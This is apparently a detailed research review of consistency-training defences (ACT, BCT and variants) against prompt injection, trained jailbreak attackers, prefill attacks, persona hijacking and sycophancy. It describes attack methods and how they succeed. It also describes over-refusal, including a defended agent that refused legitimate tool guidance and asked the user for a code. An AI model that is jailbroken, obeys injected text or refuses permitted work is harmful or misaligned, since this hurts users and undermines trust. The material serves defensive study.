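| Model | Before training | ACT, injections | BCT, injections | ACT, jailbreaks | BCT, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
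| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.0 / 60.9 | 68.3 / 58.9 | 78.2 / 59.7 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 / 80.3 | 80.4 / 76.8 | 78.2 / 78.9 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 90.3 / 69.6 | 89.3 / 67.8 | 89.1 / 68.3 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88.8 / 83.1 | 72.1 / 74.9 | 86.0 / 72.4 | 75.2 | 80.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 69.6 / 75.9 | 66.8 / 73.3 | 6.7 / 58.1 | 70.1 | 73.5 |

Injection training caused large accuracy losses in three models. BCT reduced Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy on clean tasks from 69.6 to 6.7 percent and lowered GPT-OSS-20B's MMLU score by more than 10 points. Under ACT, GPT-OSS-20B lost almost 17 points on clean tasks and 8 on MMLU, and Qwen3-1.7B lost almost 12 on clean tasks. Shah and colleagues conclude that the training roughly preserved usefulness, and they count only the Phi-4-reasoning result as an exception.

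Phi-4-reasoning may have collapsed because the researchers generated the BCT targets with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. They avoided greedy decoding when testing this model because it often made the model loop without finishing its reasoning. If the training targets also contained such loops, BCT would have taught the model to produce them. The paper does not make this connection, but it reports that settings that preserved the model's usefulness under BCT weakened its resistance to the trained attacker.

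After jailbreak training, all five models had lower MMLU accuracy with ACT than with BCT. ACT reduced accuracy by 2.7 to 7.9 points, and BCT reduced it by at most 2.4.

MMLU was the only measure of usefulness for these models, and it cannot detect over-refusal because its exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests. A model could refuse every suspicious-looking question and keep its score. The training data could encourage over-refusal, since the harmful requests came in elaborate framings and the harmless ones were plain instructions. A model could satisfy both loss terms by treating an elaborate framing as a sign of harm, and might then refuse a harmless role-play. Irpan and colleagues tested for this kind of error with XSTest and WildJailbreak. Without a similar test, it is unclear how much of ACT's near-perfect score against jailbreaks depends on over-refusal.

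### The comparison with SecAlign

Shah and colleagues also compared the two methods with SecAlign, an earlier prompt injection defence whose training data and tests they largely adopted. SecAlign uses DPO to train the model to answer the user's task rather than the injected instruction. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced the ASR on AlpacaFarm only from 63.6 to 56.5 percent, while ACT reduced it to 0.7 percent.

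The comparison is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. SecAlign's developers designed it for models that answer directly and left reasoning models to future work. In this test, the researchers applied the preference loss to the whole chain of thought as well as the answer, using the original method's settings. They also left out the ordinary instructions included in ACT and BCT training, because those prompts have no answer to reject. They present the test as evidence that reasoning models need other methods, and they put it in an appendix to avoid an unfair comparison.

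The PromptArmor filter also did poorly, leaving an ASR of 50.2 percent on AlpacaFarm. It asks a language model to find and remove injections before the main model reads the text. Qwen3-8B was used as both the filter and the main model, although PromptArmor's developers report better results with stronger models. The filter flagged only 21 percent of the attacks on AlpacaFarm and almost never quoted them accurately enough for the software to remove them. The 50.2 percent figure is a lower bound on the ASR, not an upper bound as the paper states, because the calculation assumes the best case for the filter, in which every flagged attack fails.

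### Tests on agents that use tools

All of these injection tests used a single prompt and a single reply. The greater practical danger is to agents, which read emails or web pages and then act on them over many steps. Shah and colleagues left tests on agents to future work, and by October 2026 no independent group appears to have replicated their results or tested ACT on an agent.

The closest work uses an output-level objective. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, recorded a model completing tasks with tools and then trained a copy to make the same predictions when some tool outputs contained injections. Their loss is

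$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\sum_{i} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big), \qquad h'_i \in \{h_i, \tilde h_i\}$$

Here τ is a recorded task and *i* runs over the tokens that the model wrote. The frozen model computes the next-token probabilities *q_i* from the clean history *h_i*. The model in training receives either that history or the injected version *h̃_i*. This loss trains it to match the probabilities of all the likely tokens at each point, whereas BCT trains it on which token to write. Training on clean histories helps preserve ordinary behaviour, as the clean-to-clean pairs do in ACT.

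On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks, this training lowered the ASR of Gemma-4-12B from 39.5 to 1.0 percent. The share of tasks completed fell by one percentage point to 83.5 percent without an attack, and rose from 64.0 to 80.5 percent under attack. All the attacks came from fixed sets, so the fair comparison is with the static results for ACT and BCT, which were also good on most models.

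The same tests suggest that SecAlign's approach is stronger than the Qwen3-8B comparison implies. A later version, SecAlign++, reduced the ASR of Gemma-4-12B on AgentDojo to 1.1 percent, but it also lowered the share of tasks the model completed without an attack by about 7 percentage points.

Dhouib and colleagues found that some defended agents had learned to distrust every instruction in a tool's output. In one task, changing a password required a verification code that the agent could obtain with its tools. The undefended model fetched the code and finished the task, while the defended one stopped and asked the user for the code, even though the user had told it to finish without help. To address this, Dhouib and colleagues built training tasks that the model can complete only by following legitimate guidance from a tool.

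ACT would face the same problem in an agent. It could train the model to match activations at the template tokens after each tool output, using the same history without the injection as the clean reference. The activations at these few tokens would then have to keep the legitimate guidance and exclude the injected instruction, even when both came from the same email. No one has tested whether ACT can teach a model to separate the two.

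### Why two papers rank ACT and BCT differently

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT worked much better than ACT against jailbreaks, while Shah and colleagues found that ACT worked better. The two studies used different models and differed in several other ways.

The most important difference may be the token positions at which the loss compares activations. Irpan and colleagues average the loss over the longest shared suffix, which includes the whole request if the jailbreak text comes before it. If the request has 54 tokens and the template has 6, the template tokens are a tenth of the positions averaged. Shah and colleagues compute the loss only on the template tokens, just before the model begins its reply. Training the Gemma 3 models, on which ACT did poorly, with a loss on the template tokens alone would test this explanation.

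Reasoning could also put BCT at a disadvantage. Irpan and colleagues trained models that answered directly, and they switched off reasoning in Gemini. In a reasoning model, BCT spreads its loss over a long chain of thought, in which perhaps only a few tokens decide whether the model refuses. The model may then learn to refuse after a particular line of reasoning. In support of this, Shah and colleagues report that most BCT models complied when given a chain of thought that favoured complying in place of their own, while ACT models still refused.

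Irpan and colleagues also had roughly ten times as many jailbreak pairs as Shah and colleagues, and they tuned the learning rate for each method. Shah and colleagues adjusted ACT's settings for each model but used the same BCT settings for all of them, with a learning rate half of ACT's in all the jailbreak runs. BCT might therefore have done better in their experiments with more data and tuning.

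How the researchers chose between training runs could also have affected ACT's strength. Irpan and colleagues preferred runs that also answered harmless requests, which favours milder defences. Shah and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data, a criterion that did not directly penalise over-refusal. This cannot explain the whole difference, because Irpan and colleagues struggled to get a low ASR from ACT on Gemini in any of their runs.

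A third comparison, by Gautam and colleagues, does little to settle the question. AttCT gave the largest average gains against jailbreaks across five models, but its lead over ACT was within the margin of error. BCT seems to have failed for reasons specific to their experiments. The ASR of Gemma 3 27B on ClearHarm was 49 percent before BCT on jailbreak prompts and 51 percent after, whereas Irpan and colleagues had sharply reduced the same model's ASR on that benchmark with BCT. Gautam and colleagues may have undertrained BCT on jailbreaks, as they probably did on sycophancy.

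A fair test would use a model that can answer with or without reasoning, such as Qwen3-8B, and give both methods the same data and amount of tuning. The evidence so far favours ACT for defending reasoning models against trained attackers, but it doesn't show that reasoning causes ACT's advantage.

### The failure of adversarial logit pairing

An earlier matching defence seemed strong until other researchers tested it with stronger attacks. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and on copies with small changes meant to cause errors. They added a penalty to the usual training loss for differences between a network's logits (its raw scores for each class) on the two versions. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they reported 27.9 percent accuracy under an attack that had reduced the best earlier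 defence to 1.5 percent.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) repeated the test in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They kept the same limit on how far the attack could change each pixel but let it search for more steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. The attack follows the gradient of the network's error to find harmful changes. Logit pairing had made the error surface bumpier around each image, so a short search got stuck before it found the harmful changes that still existed.

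The same thing could happen with language models. A trained attacker improves by learning from partial successes. If a defended model refuses nearly every early attempt, the attacker has little to learn from and may fail even though a working jailbreak exists. The ASR of 0 percent for Qwen3-8B under ACT therefore shows only that one attacker failed within its budget, and a stronger one might succeed. The high ASRs for injections and for Gemma are more conclusive, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists.

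These tests are harder than those of Irpan and colleagues, who used only fixed jailbreaks, because the attackers were trained. But the attackers worked only through text, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that attacks using the model's gradients might succeed. All five models have public weights, so anyone who downloads a defended version can compute those gradients.

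## Lost helpfulness and weakened refusal

Besides lowering accuracy on ordinary tasks, as it did in several reasoning models, matching activations may lead a model to ignore context it should use or to answer harmful requests it used to refuse. Gautam and colleagues report a possible case of each. MLPCT lowered a model's scores when the prompt described harmless historical figures, and AttCT made a model that had refused almost everything much easier to jailbreak.

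### Biographical facts about 44 people

In the persona experiment, the prompt contained facts about one person, such as a birthplace, hobby or diet, as questions and answers. The experiment used 24 harmful personas (14 historical figures, including Stalin and Genghis Khan, and 10 fictional villains) and 20 benign ones, including Marie Curie, Gandhi and Mozart. After 0, 4, 16 or 32 facts, the model answered two questions about its identity and two about its values, including one about ruling the world, three times each. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the model spoke as the person and scored its answers about values for alignment from 0 to 100, where higher means safer.

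The 200 training pairs were all about Hitler. In each pair, the manipulated prompt put between 4 and 32 facts about him before a question, and the clean prompt was the question alone. The researchers added 200 everyday instructions to preserve general ability. The table gives the results with 32 facts. Each cell shows the percentage of replies in which the model took on the identity, followed by the alignment score.

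| Personas | Before training | BCT | MLPCT | AttCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 harmful | 93 / 11 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 49 / 49 | 39 / 69 |
| 20 benign | 97 / 90 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 60 | 52 / 98 | 49 / 96 |

BCT got perfect scores, but it removed the benign personas along with the harmful ones. A teacher who supplied Marie Curie's biography for a history lesson might get the ordinary assistant instead of a Curie persona, and the alignment score would not reflect this loss. Training on Gandhi instead of Hitler gave the same result, so the model seems to learn not to adopt any persona from biographical facts. That may be acceptable, since biographical facts alone are not a request to play someone. The experiment doesn't show whether the model can still play a role when a user asks it to.

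AttCT roughly halved adoption of both benign and harmful personas, so it didn't single out the harmful ones either. The difference in alignment between benign and harmful personas shrank from 79 points to 49 in Gautam and colleagues' figures, although they write that it widened. The benign score stayed high under AttCT, at 98, but about half of the harmful attempts still succeeded.

ACT's results varied widely between personas. The model never adopted the identity of Hitler, Saddam Hussein or Gaddafi, but it always adopted Attila's, and it adopted Genghis Khan's and Rasputin's 83 percent of the time. Gautam and colleagues suggest that ACT suppresses personas with explicit ideological content but misses those defined by their life story. That explanation fits other personas poorly, since the model still adopted Mao's and Mussolini's identities half the time and never adopted Darwin's or Pythagoras's.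 Each rate comes from only six replies, so much of the variation may be chance, though the difference between Hitler and Attila probably isn't.

### The MLPCT score of 60

In their post, Gautam and colleagues conclude that MLPCT makes the model lose its ability to engage constructively with biographical context, even for harmless personas. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the averages. MLPCT's alignment score is exactly 60 for each of the 20 benign personas and exactly 100 for each of the 24 harmful ones. Six free-text replies per persona are unlikely to produce such uniform averages unless the replies were almost identical. But a model that ignored the biographical facts would give the same replies for both groups, and should get the same score for both.

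Either the MLPCT model still responds differently to harmful and benign personas, or the scoring treats them differently. According to a figure caption in the paper, MLPCT's scores stay constant as the number of facts changes. If that includes zero facts, where harmful and benign personas have identical prompts, the 40-point difference cannot come from the model.

The ACT results show a similar pattern. The four benign personas that the model never adopted have the lowest alignment scores of the 20, between 60 and 80, while the three harmful personas it never adopted score 98 or more. Perhaps the judge scored a plain assistant's answer lower when the persona was benign, although BCT's uniform 100 doesn't fit this explanation. Reading the replies would probably settle the question. Without that, the drop from 90 to 60 is a warning about MLPCT but doesn't show what the model lost.

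The four test questions were also among the 19 used in training, so about a fifth of the training pairs probably contained a test question. The results therefore show that the training carries over to new personas, but leave open whether it carries over to new questions. The model is Gemma 3 27B in the paper's main text but Gemma 2 27B in the appendix and results table. The appendix also gives each persona 16 facts, yet describes drawing up to 32 of them without repetition.

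### Too much invariance in image classifiers

Research on image classifiers explains why ignoring more of the input can be a fault. Most early work on robustness tried to stop classifiers from reacting to tiny, irrelevant changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the opposite error, in which a classifier fails to react to a change that matters. If *o*(*x*) is the correct label of an image *x*, they call a change Δ*x*

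$$\text{a nuisance if } o(x+\Delta x) = o(x), \qquad \text{semantic if } o(x+\Delta x) \neq o(x)$$

A good classifier ignores nuisance changes and responds to semantic ones. A classifier is too invariant if a semantic change leaves its output, or its internal state at some layer, unchanged.

To show how far this can go, they built a network that can also run in reverse. It turns an image into 1,000 class scores plus many other numbers that play no part in the classification. They combined the class scores of one image with the other numbers from a second image and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the same class scores as the first.

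A useless model can also be perfectly robust by the usual measure. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that assigns every image the same label, so no change to an image can alter its answer. The frozen reference in consistency training prevents the same collapse.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured the problem in working classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered handwritten digits slightly to make people read a different digit, for example by changing 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5. In one test, an ordinary classifier agreed with people on 80 percent of the images that they read as a new digit, while three classifiers designed to be robust agreed on only 38 to 58 percent.

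Another defence was mathematically proven to be at least 87 percent accurate as long as no pixel changed by more than a set amount. On 50 digits altered by hand within that limit, its labels matched people's only 12 percent of the time. The proof was correct, but its measure of accuracy counted the original label as right even when the digit had become a different one.

Such defences treat a change to the input as irrelevant if it is small enough. But some changes that alter the correct label are smaller than others that don't, so no single size limit separates them. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a similarity measure without this flaw is as hard as solving the classification task.

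### When added text should change the answer

A wrapper can be irrelevant to one question but change the meaning of another. Suppose a patient asks, "Which antibiotic should I take for strep throat? (A) amoxicillin (B) azithromycin". A doctor would normally choose amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

| Text before the question | Right answer | Answer with zero ACT loss on this pair |
|---|---|---|
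| none | A | A |
| I think it is B. | A | A |
| I am allergic to penicillin. | B | A |

If the ACT loss is zero, the model chooses the letter from the same internal state as it would for the plain question, so it chooses the same letter. Ignoring the added remark is right for the opinion but dangerous for the allergy. The loss formula is the same for both remarks, so only the developer's choice of training pairs distinguishes them.

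In a longer reply, the later tokens can still attend to the allergy, so the model might recommend amoxicillin and then add a warning.

The argument from image classifiers applies only partly to ACT. Defences for image classifiers require the same answer for every change below a certain size, which unavoidably includes some semantic changes. A developer who uses ACT chooses the wrappers and can leave out relevant details such as a user's allergies. But a model trained to ignore opinions may learn a broader rule, such as ignoring whatever the user says before a question. Varying the wrappers does not prevent this if all of them are irrelevant, because training never includes a case where the added text should change the answer.

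Tramèr and colleagues also limit their result to a classifier's final answers and write that it "implies nothing about the model's feature layers". They cite a study that found that robust classifiers are less likely to give nearly the same internal scores to images of different classes. Robustness training can therefore make a network's answers too invariant while making its internal states more informative. Their theorem doesn't predict how training with a loss on internal states will affect a language model.

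Tests on language models suggest that the trade-off does exist for defences against sycophancy. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), models trained only to resist wrong arguments lost much of their ability to accept right ones. Training on both kinds of argument gave the best overall accuracy. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a test in which the user tentatively suggested the right answer to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. Models trained with the paper's method accepted the correction in 65 to 80 percent of cases. The paper warns that training for scepticism alone can make models reject true information.

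But balanced training may not be enough. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared several interventions and found that those that made models yield less to users' unsupported claims often also made them update less on good evidence, even when the researchers optimised for resistance and updating together.

The same pattern appears between models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 adopted a position endorsed by the user 21 percent of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When a source described as reliable endorsed the position, the rates were 27 percent for Opus 5 and 98 percent for Sonnet 5. On half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the user or source gave the correct answer. Opus 5 looks much better on sycophancy alone, but it also made little use of information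 it had reason to trust.

In the sycophancy tests that produced near-zero bias rates for ACT, MLPCT and AttCT, the suggested answer was always wrong, so a model could have a bias rate of zero either by weighing suggestions sensibly or by ignoring them all. To tell these apart, researchers could take questions that the model gets wrong, have a reliable source supply the right answer, and compare how often the model accepts it before and after training.

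### Jailbreaks in five models

Gautam and colleagues trained five models for 500 steps each on jailbreaks that had worked on them. They then tested each model on 100 requests each from ClearHarm, JailbreakBench and a held-out part of WildJailbreak. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for the three sources, in that order.

| Model | Before training | AttCT | MLPCT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
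| Gemma 3 4B | 51 / 42 / 32 | 23 / 11 / 21 | 52 / 37 / 34 | 61 / 34 / 38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49 / 34 / 29 | 24 / 14 / 27 | 50 / 32 / 38 | 51 / 33 / 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 / 19 / 31 | 31 / 17 / 27 | 36 / 21 / 20 | 27 / 20 / 22 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6 / 2 / 5 | 27 / 22 / 25 | 11 / 3 / 6 | 8 / 3 / 6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 / 20 / 17 | 30 / 18 / 25 | 36 / 25 / 27 | 34 / 23 / 22 |

The table leaves out ACT because the paper is inconsistent about whether ACT was tested on jailbreaks. Its summary table lists average ASRs for ACT, but according to the caption of the per-model results table, ACT was not evaluated on jailbreaks. The three ACT averages are also identical to those for BCT, which suggests a copying error. No reliable figures therefore support the paper's claim that AttCT's lead over ACT is within the margin of error.

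AttCT more than halved the ASR of both Gemma models on ClearHarm and JailbreakBench, though it hardly helped the larger one on WildJailbreak. MLPCT and BCT had little effect on the ASR of any model. With them, the ASR rose in 21 of 30 comparisons, but most of the increases could be due to chance.

AttCT did the most serious harm to Qwen3 4B, which refused nearly everything before training. After AttCT, it complied with about a quarter of the requests from each source. With 100 requests per source, each of the three increases is about four times its standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of requests. This harm is not visible in the averages over five models. On JailbreakBench, AttCT lowered the average ASR from 23 to 16 percent even though it raised Qwen3 4B's from 2 to 22 percent.

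All three representation-level methods also made Gemma 3 27B refuse less after training on conversations about repeated rejection.

### Possible reasons for the harm to Qwen3 4B

The paper notes that Qwen3 4B had little room to improve, which explains why training didn't help but not why AttCT did so much harm. The small training set may have contributed. Fewer requests passed the filter for Qwen3 4B than for Gemma 3 4B, so with the same number of steps and batch size, it would have trained on each one about 2.7 times as often, and it may have overfitted. But MLPCT and BCT used the same filtered requests and raised Qwen3 4B's ASR by at most 5 points. So a shortage of data could explain the harm only if the attention loss is especially sensitive to it.

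AttCT may also have removed a cue that Qwen3 4B needed. An elaborate role-play wrapper around a request is itself a warning sign, and a cautious model might refuse partly because of it. If AttCT's loss includes attention to the wrapper, it trains the model to ignore it. This could help models that the wrapper usually misleads, but a model that uses the wrapper as a warning would lose that defence. This would fit the opposite results for Gemma and Qwen3 4B, but nobody has tested it.

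Another experiment by Gautam and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that attention to the wrapper decides the outcome. They took up to 200 harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B refused when clean, and added several kinds of wrapper. Attention from the request's tokens shifted towards harmful wrappers by about the same amount whether the model then complied or refused. Adjusting the attention scores of selected heads also had only weak and inconsistent effects on compliance. But the experiment did not include Qwen3 4B and compared broad averages, so a few heads in that model could still depend on the wrapper.

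The damage could also come from training that weakens the model's refusal of plain harmful requests. AttCT's loss could keep falling while this happened, because it never measures the trained model on the clean prompt. Gautam and colleagues name the sources of their test requests but do not say whether they added jailbreak text, so the table does not distinguish this explanation from the loss of a warning cue. Measuring the ASR on plain and wrapped versions of the same requests would distinguish them.

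The five models' ASRs were closer together after AttCT. On WildJailbreak, they ranged from 5 to 32 percent before training and were all between 21 and 27 percent afterward. On ClearHarm, the range narrowed from 6–51 percent to 23–31 percent. AttCT may have disrupted the process that determines whether each model refuses, which would raise low ASRs and lower high ones. Some of Gemma's improvement might then not reflect better recognition of harm. Broad damage to the models' abilities seems unlikely, because Qwen3 4B kept its accuracy on ordinary questions. But those questions don't test refusal, and the paper doesn't compare the models' replies to harmful requests before and after training.

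If plain refusals did weaken, a developer could protect them by adding plain harmful requests as clean-to-clean pairs, with the starting model's states as the reference. The harmless instructions that Shah and colleagues used for this purpose would not be enough, because they contain nothing for the model to refuse. For a model like Qwen3 4B, skipping jailbreak training may be better, since even perfect training would have lowered its ASR by no more than 6 points.

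## Prefilled answers, where the loss has nothing to learn from

Role-play framings and suggested answers are part of the prompt, where they can change the states that ACT, MLPCT and AttCT compare. A prefill is part of the reply, so it follows the whole prompt and none of the prompt's tokens can attend to it. Matching those tokens' states should therefore teach the model nothing about prefills. Gautam and colleagues trained two models on prefills with each method. AttCT had almost no effect, as expected, but ACT made both models worse.

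### Why the loss starts at zero

Suppose the request is "Do X" and the attacker prefills the reply with "Yes of course". Counting each word and the marker that opens the reply as one token each, the clean sequence has three tokens and the wrapped sequence has six. In a toy transformer, each token's state is a single number, and each layer adds to it the average of the numbers at that position and all earlier ones.

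| Position | Token | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | Clean run, after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | X | 4 | 7 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | reply marker | 6 | 10 | 17 | 17 |
| 4 | Yes | 8 | 13 | 21.5 | none |
| 5 | of | 10 | 16 | 26 | none |
| 6 | course | 12 | 19 | 30.5 | none |

The first three tokens have the same states with or without the prefill. For example, the reply marker's state after layer 1 is 6 plus the average of 2, 4 and 6 in both runs. If the three extra words came before the request, the state of "Do" after layer 1 would be 10 instead of 4, and the loss would have a difference to reduce.

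The same is true of a real transformer at the start of training, when both runs use the same weights. A shared token enters the first layer with the same state in both runs, because that state depends only on the token and its position. If all shared tokens enter a layer with the same states in both runs, each attention head computes the same pattern for them and copies the same information. The MLP then receives the same input at each position and produces the same hidden state and output, so the shared tokens also enter the next layer with the same states. The same reasoning applies at every layer up to the last.

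With all states and patterns equal, ACT's squared distance is zero, MLPCT's cosine is one and AttCT's divergence is zero. All three losses are then zero, the lowest value they can take, and the gradient of a smooth function at its minimum is zero. For ACT, the formula shows this directly:

$$\nabla_\theta \left\| h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}} \right\|^2 = 2\left(\frac{\partial h_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\!\big(h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}}\big) = 0$$

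Here *h*_θ is the state on the wrapped sequence and *h*_ref is the reference activation. The bracket on the right is zero, so it doesn't matter how strongly the weights influence the state.

If every gradient is zero, the optimiser leaves the model unchanged. Weight decay, which shrinks the trained weights slightly at each step, makes no difference because LoRA normally starts with the matrix *B* at zero, so the product *BA* stays at zero however much *A* shrinks.

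If another loss changes the weights, the matching loss becomes positive and pulls the prompt's states back towards their starting values. On prefill data, ACT is therefore the same as the clean-to-clean term that Shah and colleagues use to protect ordinary behaviour, except that the prompts are harmful requests.

### Where BCT gets its signal

BCT works on the model's predictions, and the prefill does affect the predictions made after it begins. For prefills, Gautam and colleagues use a variant of BCT that doesn't need a complete clean answer. They take the starting model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to the clean prompt, *p*_clean, and train the model to predict the same distribution all along the prefill:

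$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=n}^{n+k-1} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, q_t\big) + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

The clean sequence has *n* tokens, the prefill has *k*, and *q_t* is the trained model's next-token prediction at position *t*. The last term is ordinary fine-tuning on example refusals, which the researchers added to keep the model from drifting into complying with everything.

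In the six-token example, the sum covers positions 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the starting model begins its reply to the plain request with a refusing word 90 percent of the time. The table shows the divergence if that probability drops once the prefill begins, with all other words grouped as a single alternative.

| Position | Text so far ends with | Probability of a refusing word | Divergence from the clean prediction |
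|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | reply marker | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.05 | 2.38 |
| 5 | of | 0.02 | 3.20 |

The average is 1.86, so BCT has a large error to correct where the other losses have none. Training raises the probability of a refusal at positions 4 and 5, which teaches the model to interrupt a sentence it appears to have started.

The sum leaves out position 6, although the prediction there determines the first word the model writes itself, so the model must generalise from the earlier positions. If the prefill were a single token, the sum would contain only position 3, and the matching part of BCT's loss would also start at zero.

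### Prefill attack rates

Gautam and colleagues trained on harmful requests from ClearHarm, with 23 prefills for each request, and tested on 50 requests from another collection, AdvBench, each with its own prefill. They measured the prefill attack rate (PAR), which is the share of requests the model complies with when its reply is prefilled minus the share it complies with without a prefill. The table gives the PAR in percent, then Llama's score on a capability test.

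| Training | PAR, Llama 3.1 8B | PAR, Gemma 3 27B | Capability score, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 52 | 36 | 0.594 |
| ACT | 50 | 80 | 0.506 |
| AttCT with KL interleaving | 46 | 36 | 0.586 |
| BCT | 0 | 0 | 0.586 |
| MLPCT with BCT and KL | 0 | 0 | 0.592 |

BCT eliminated the effect of the prefills in both models while barely lowering the capability score. It is unclear what that score measures, because the table's caption refers to G-Eval, in which a language model grades written replies, but the row is labelled MMLU.

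A result of zero on only 50 prompts doesn't rule out a small remaining weakness. If 5 percent of prefills still worked, a test of this size would find none about 8 percent of the time. The PAR would also be zero for a model that complied with every request, prefilled or not. The refusal examples in BCT's training make that unlikely here, but the paper doesn't report separate compliance rates with and without prefills.

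Those refusal examples may also account for some of BCT's success. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, refusal training alone stopped most of the prefill attacks that had worked on Llama 3 8B. Gautam and colleagues don't describe a refusal-training term for ACT or AttCT, and they didn't train a model on the refusal examples without the matching term.

The tests also don't cover harmless prefills. Developers sometimes supply the start of a reply to set its format, for instance by opening a table for the model to complete. The training data pair prefills only with harmful requests, so a BCT model might learn to break off harmless replies too.

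### Changes that a zero loss cannot produce

AttCT's results fit the proof. PAR didn't change on Gemma, and its drop from 52 to 46 percent on Llama is a net difference of three prompts out of 50. The KL term that Gautam and colleagues added to AttCT also starts at zero, because the current model and the starting model make the same predictions at first.

ACT should have left the models unchanged too. Instead, Gemma's PAR more than doubled and Llama's capability score fell by almost nine points out of 100. The paper's text says PAR stayed around the baseline after ACT and AttCT, which is true of three of the four results but not of ACT on Gemma. The paper's summary gives an average of 65 percent for ACT over the two models, so the 80 percent for Gemma is not a misprint confined to one table.

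Some of the rise in Gemma's PAR could come from subtracting the rate of compliance with plain requests. A PAR of 80 percent means that at least 80 percent of the prefilled requests succeeded after training. If prefills were equally successful before training, when the PAR was 36 percent, the untrained model must have complied with at least 44 percent of the plain requests. ACT would then have taught it to refuse the plain requests without affecting the prefilled ones. That is possible, but it would still be a change in the model, as would the loss of capability in Llama.

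The proof assumes that the loss compares each shared token with itself, but the descriptions of the method leave some doubt about this. The appendix applies the matching losses to the shared prompt, while the main text says training starts at the token where the two sequences diverge. Gautam and colleagues' post describes matching over the longest common suffix, which a prefill pair doesn't have, because the clean sequence ends with the reply marker and the wrapped one with the last prefilled word.

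A program that aligned the two sequences at their ends anyway would compare "course" with the reply marker, "of" with "X" and "Yes" with "Do". In the toy model, the activations in each of these pairs are 13.5 apart after layer 2, a squared distance of about 182. Training on such mismatched pairs could well damage the model's abilities and its refusals. It may also explain the trouble Irpan and colleagues had when they applied the loss at all positions.

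Another possible cause is the bug that made early AttCT models incoherent. The prefill experiments still used KL interleaving for AttCT, which was the original remedy for that incoherence, so they may have been run before the bug was fixed.

The damage is consistent with an unintended training signal that the KL term limited. ACT, for which the paper mentions no KL term, harmed both models, while AttCT with the KL term did not. MLPCT also caused problems when used alone. This inference rests on a handful of runs, which don't show whether the signal came from the old bug or from misaligned tokens.

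Rounding is a less likely cause. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order for sequences of different lengths, so states that should be equal differ in their last digits. AdamW's rescaling can turn these tiny errors into weight updates of normal size. But once these updates noticeably changed the prompt's states, the loss would pull them back.

The post doesn't discuss ACT's result on Gemma. *ACT Sycophancy Checkpoints*, a model card by Sukratii, one of the paper's co-authors, describes the standard ACT loss for the sycophancy runs. This loss would also be zero on correctly aligned prefill pairs. The quickest check would be to print the loss at the first training step of the prefill runs. A value well above rounding error would mean the program was comparing states that should not have been paired, or states from differently prepared inputs.

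### The repair of MLPCT

MLPCT has the same zero loss on prefills, yet Gautam and colleagues report that training with it alone degraded the models and made them less coherent. They give no scores for these runs. Their remedy was to combine it with two other losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} + \lambda_{\text{mlp}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLPCT}} + \lambda_{\text{kl}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

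In this combination, BCT trains the model to resist prefills, and the other two terms limit the side effects. Once BCT changes the attention weights, the MLP states on the prompt change too, and the MLPCT term pulls them back towards their values in the starting model. The KL term pulls the predictions back in the same way.

The combined method lowered the PAR to zero, as BCT alone did. Gautam and colleagues say that it preserves coherence slightly better, but the capability scores are close, at 0.592 against 0.586. They didn't test BCT with only the KL term added, so MLPCT may contribute nothing.

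The paper's summary table lists the PAR of zero under plain MLPCT, which makes MLPCT look like a defence against prefills. But a caption in the post says that MLPCT and AttCT bring no meaningful improvement.

### Reasoning written by the undefended model

Shah and colleagues found that ACT can still protect models against prefilled text. They took jailbreak prompts that the undefended model had answered, along with the reasoning it had written before complying. They then gave a defended model each prompt with that reasoning in place of its own, and let it write only the final answer.

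ACT models refused at least 98 percent of the time in all five model families, while most BCT models gave way and complied.

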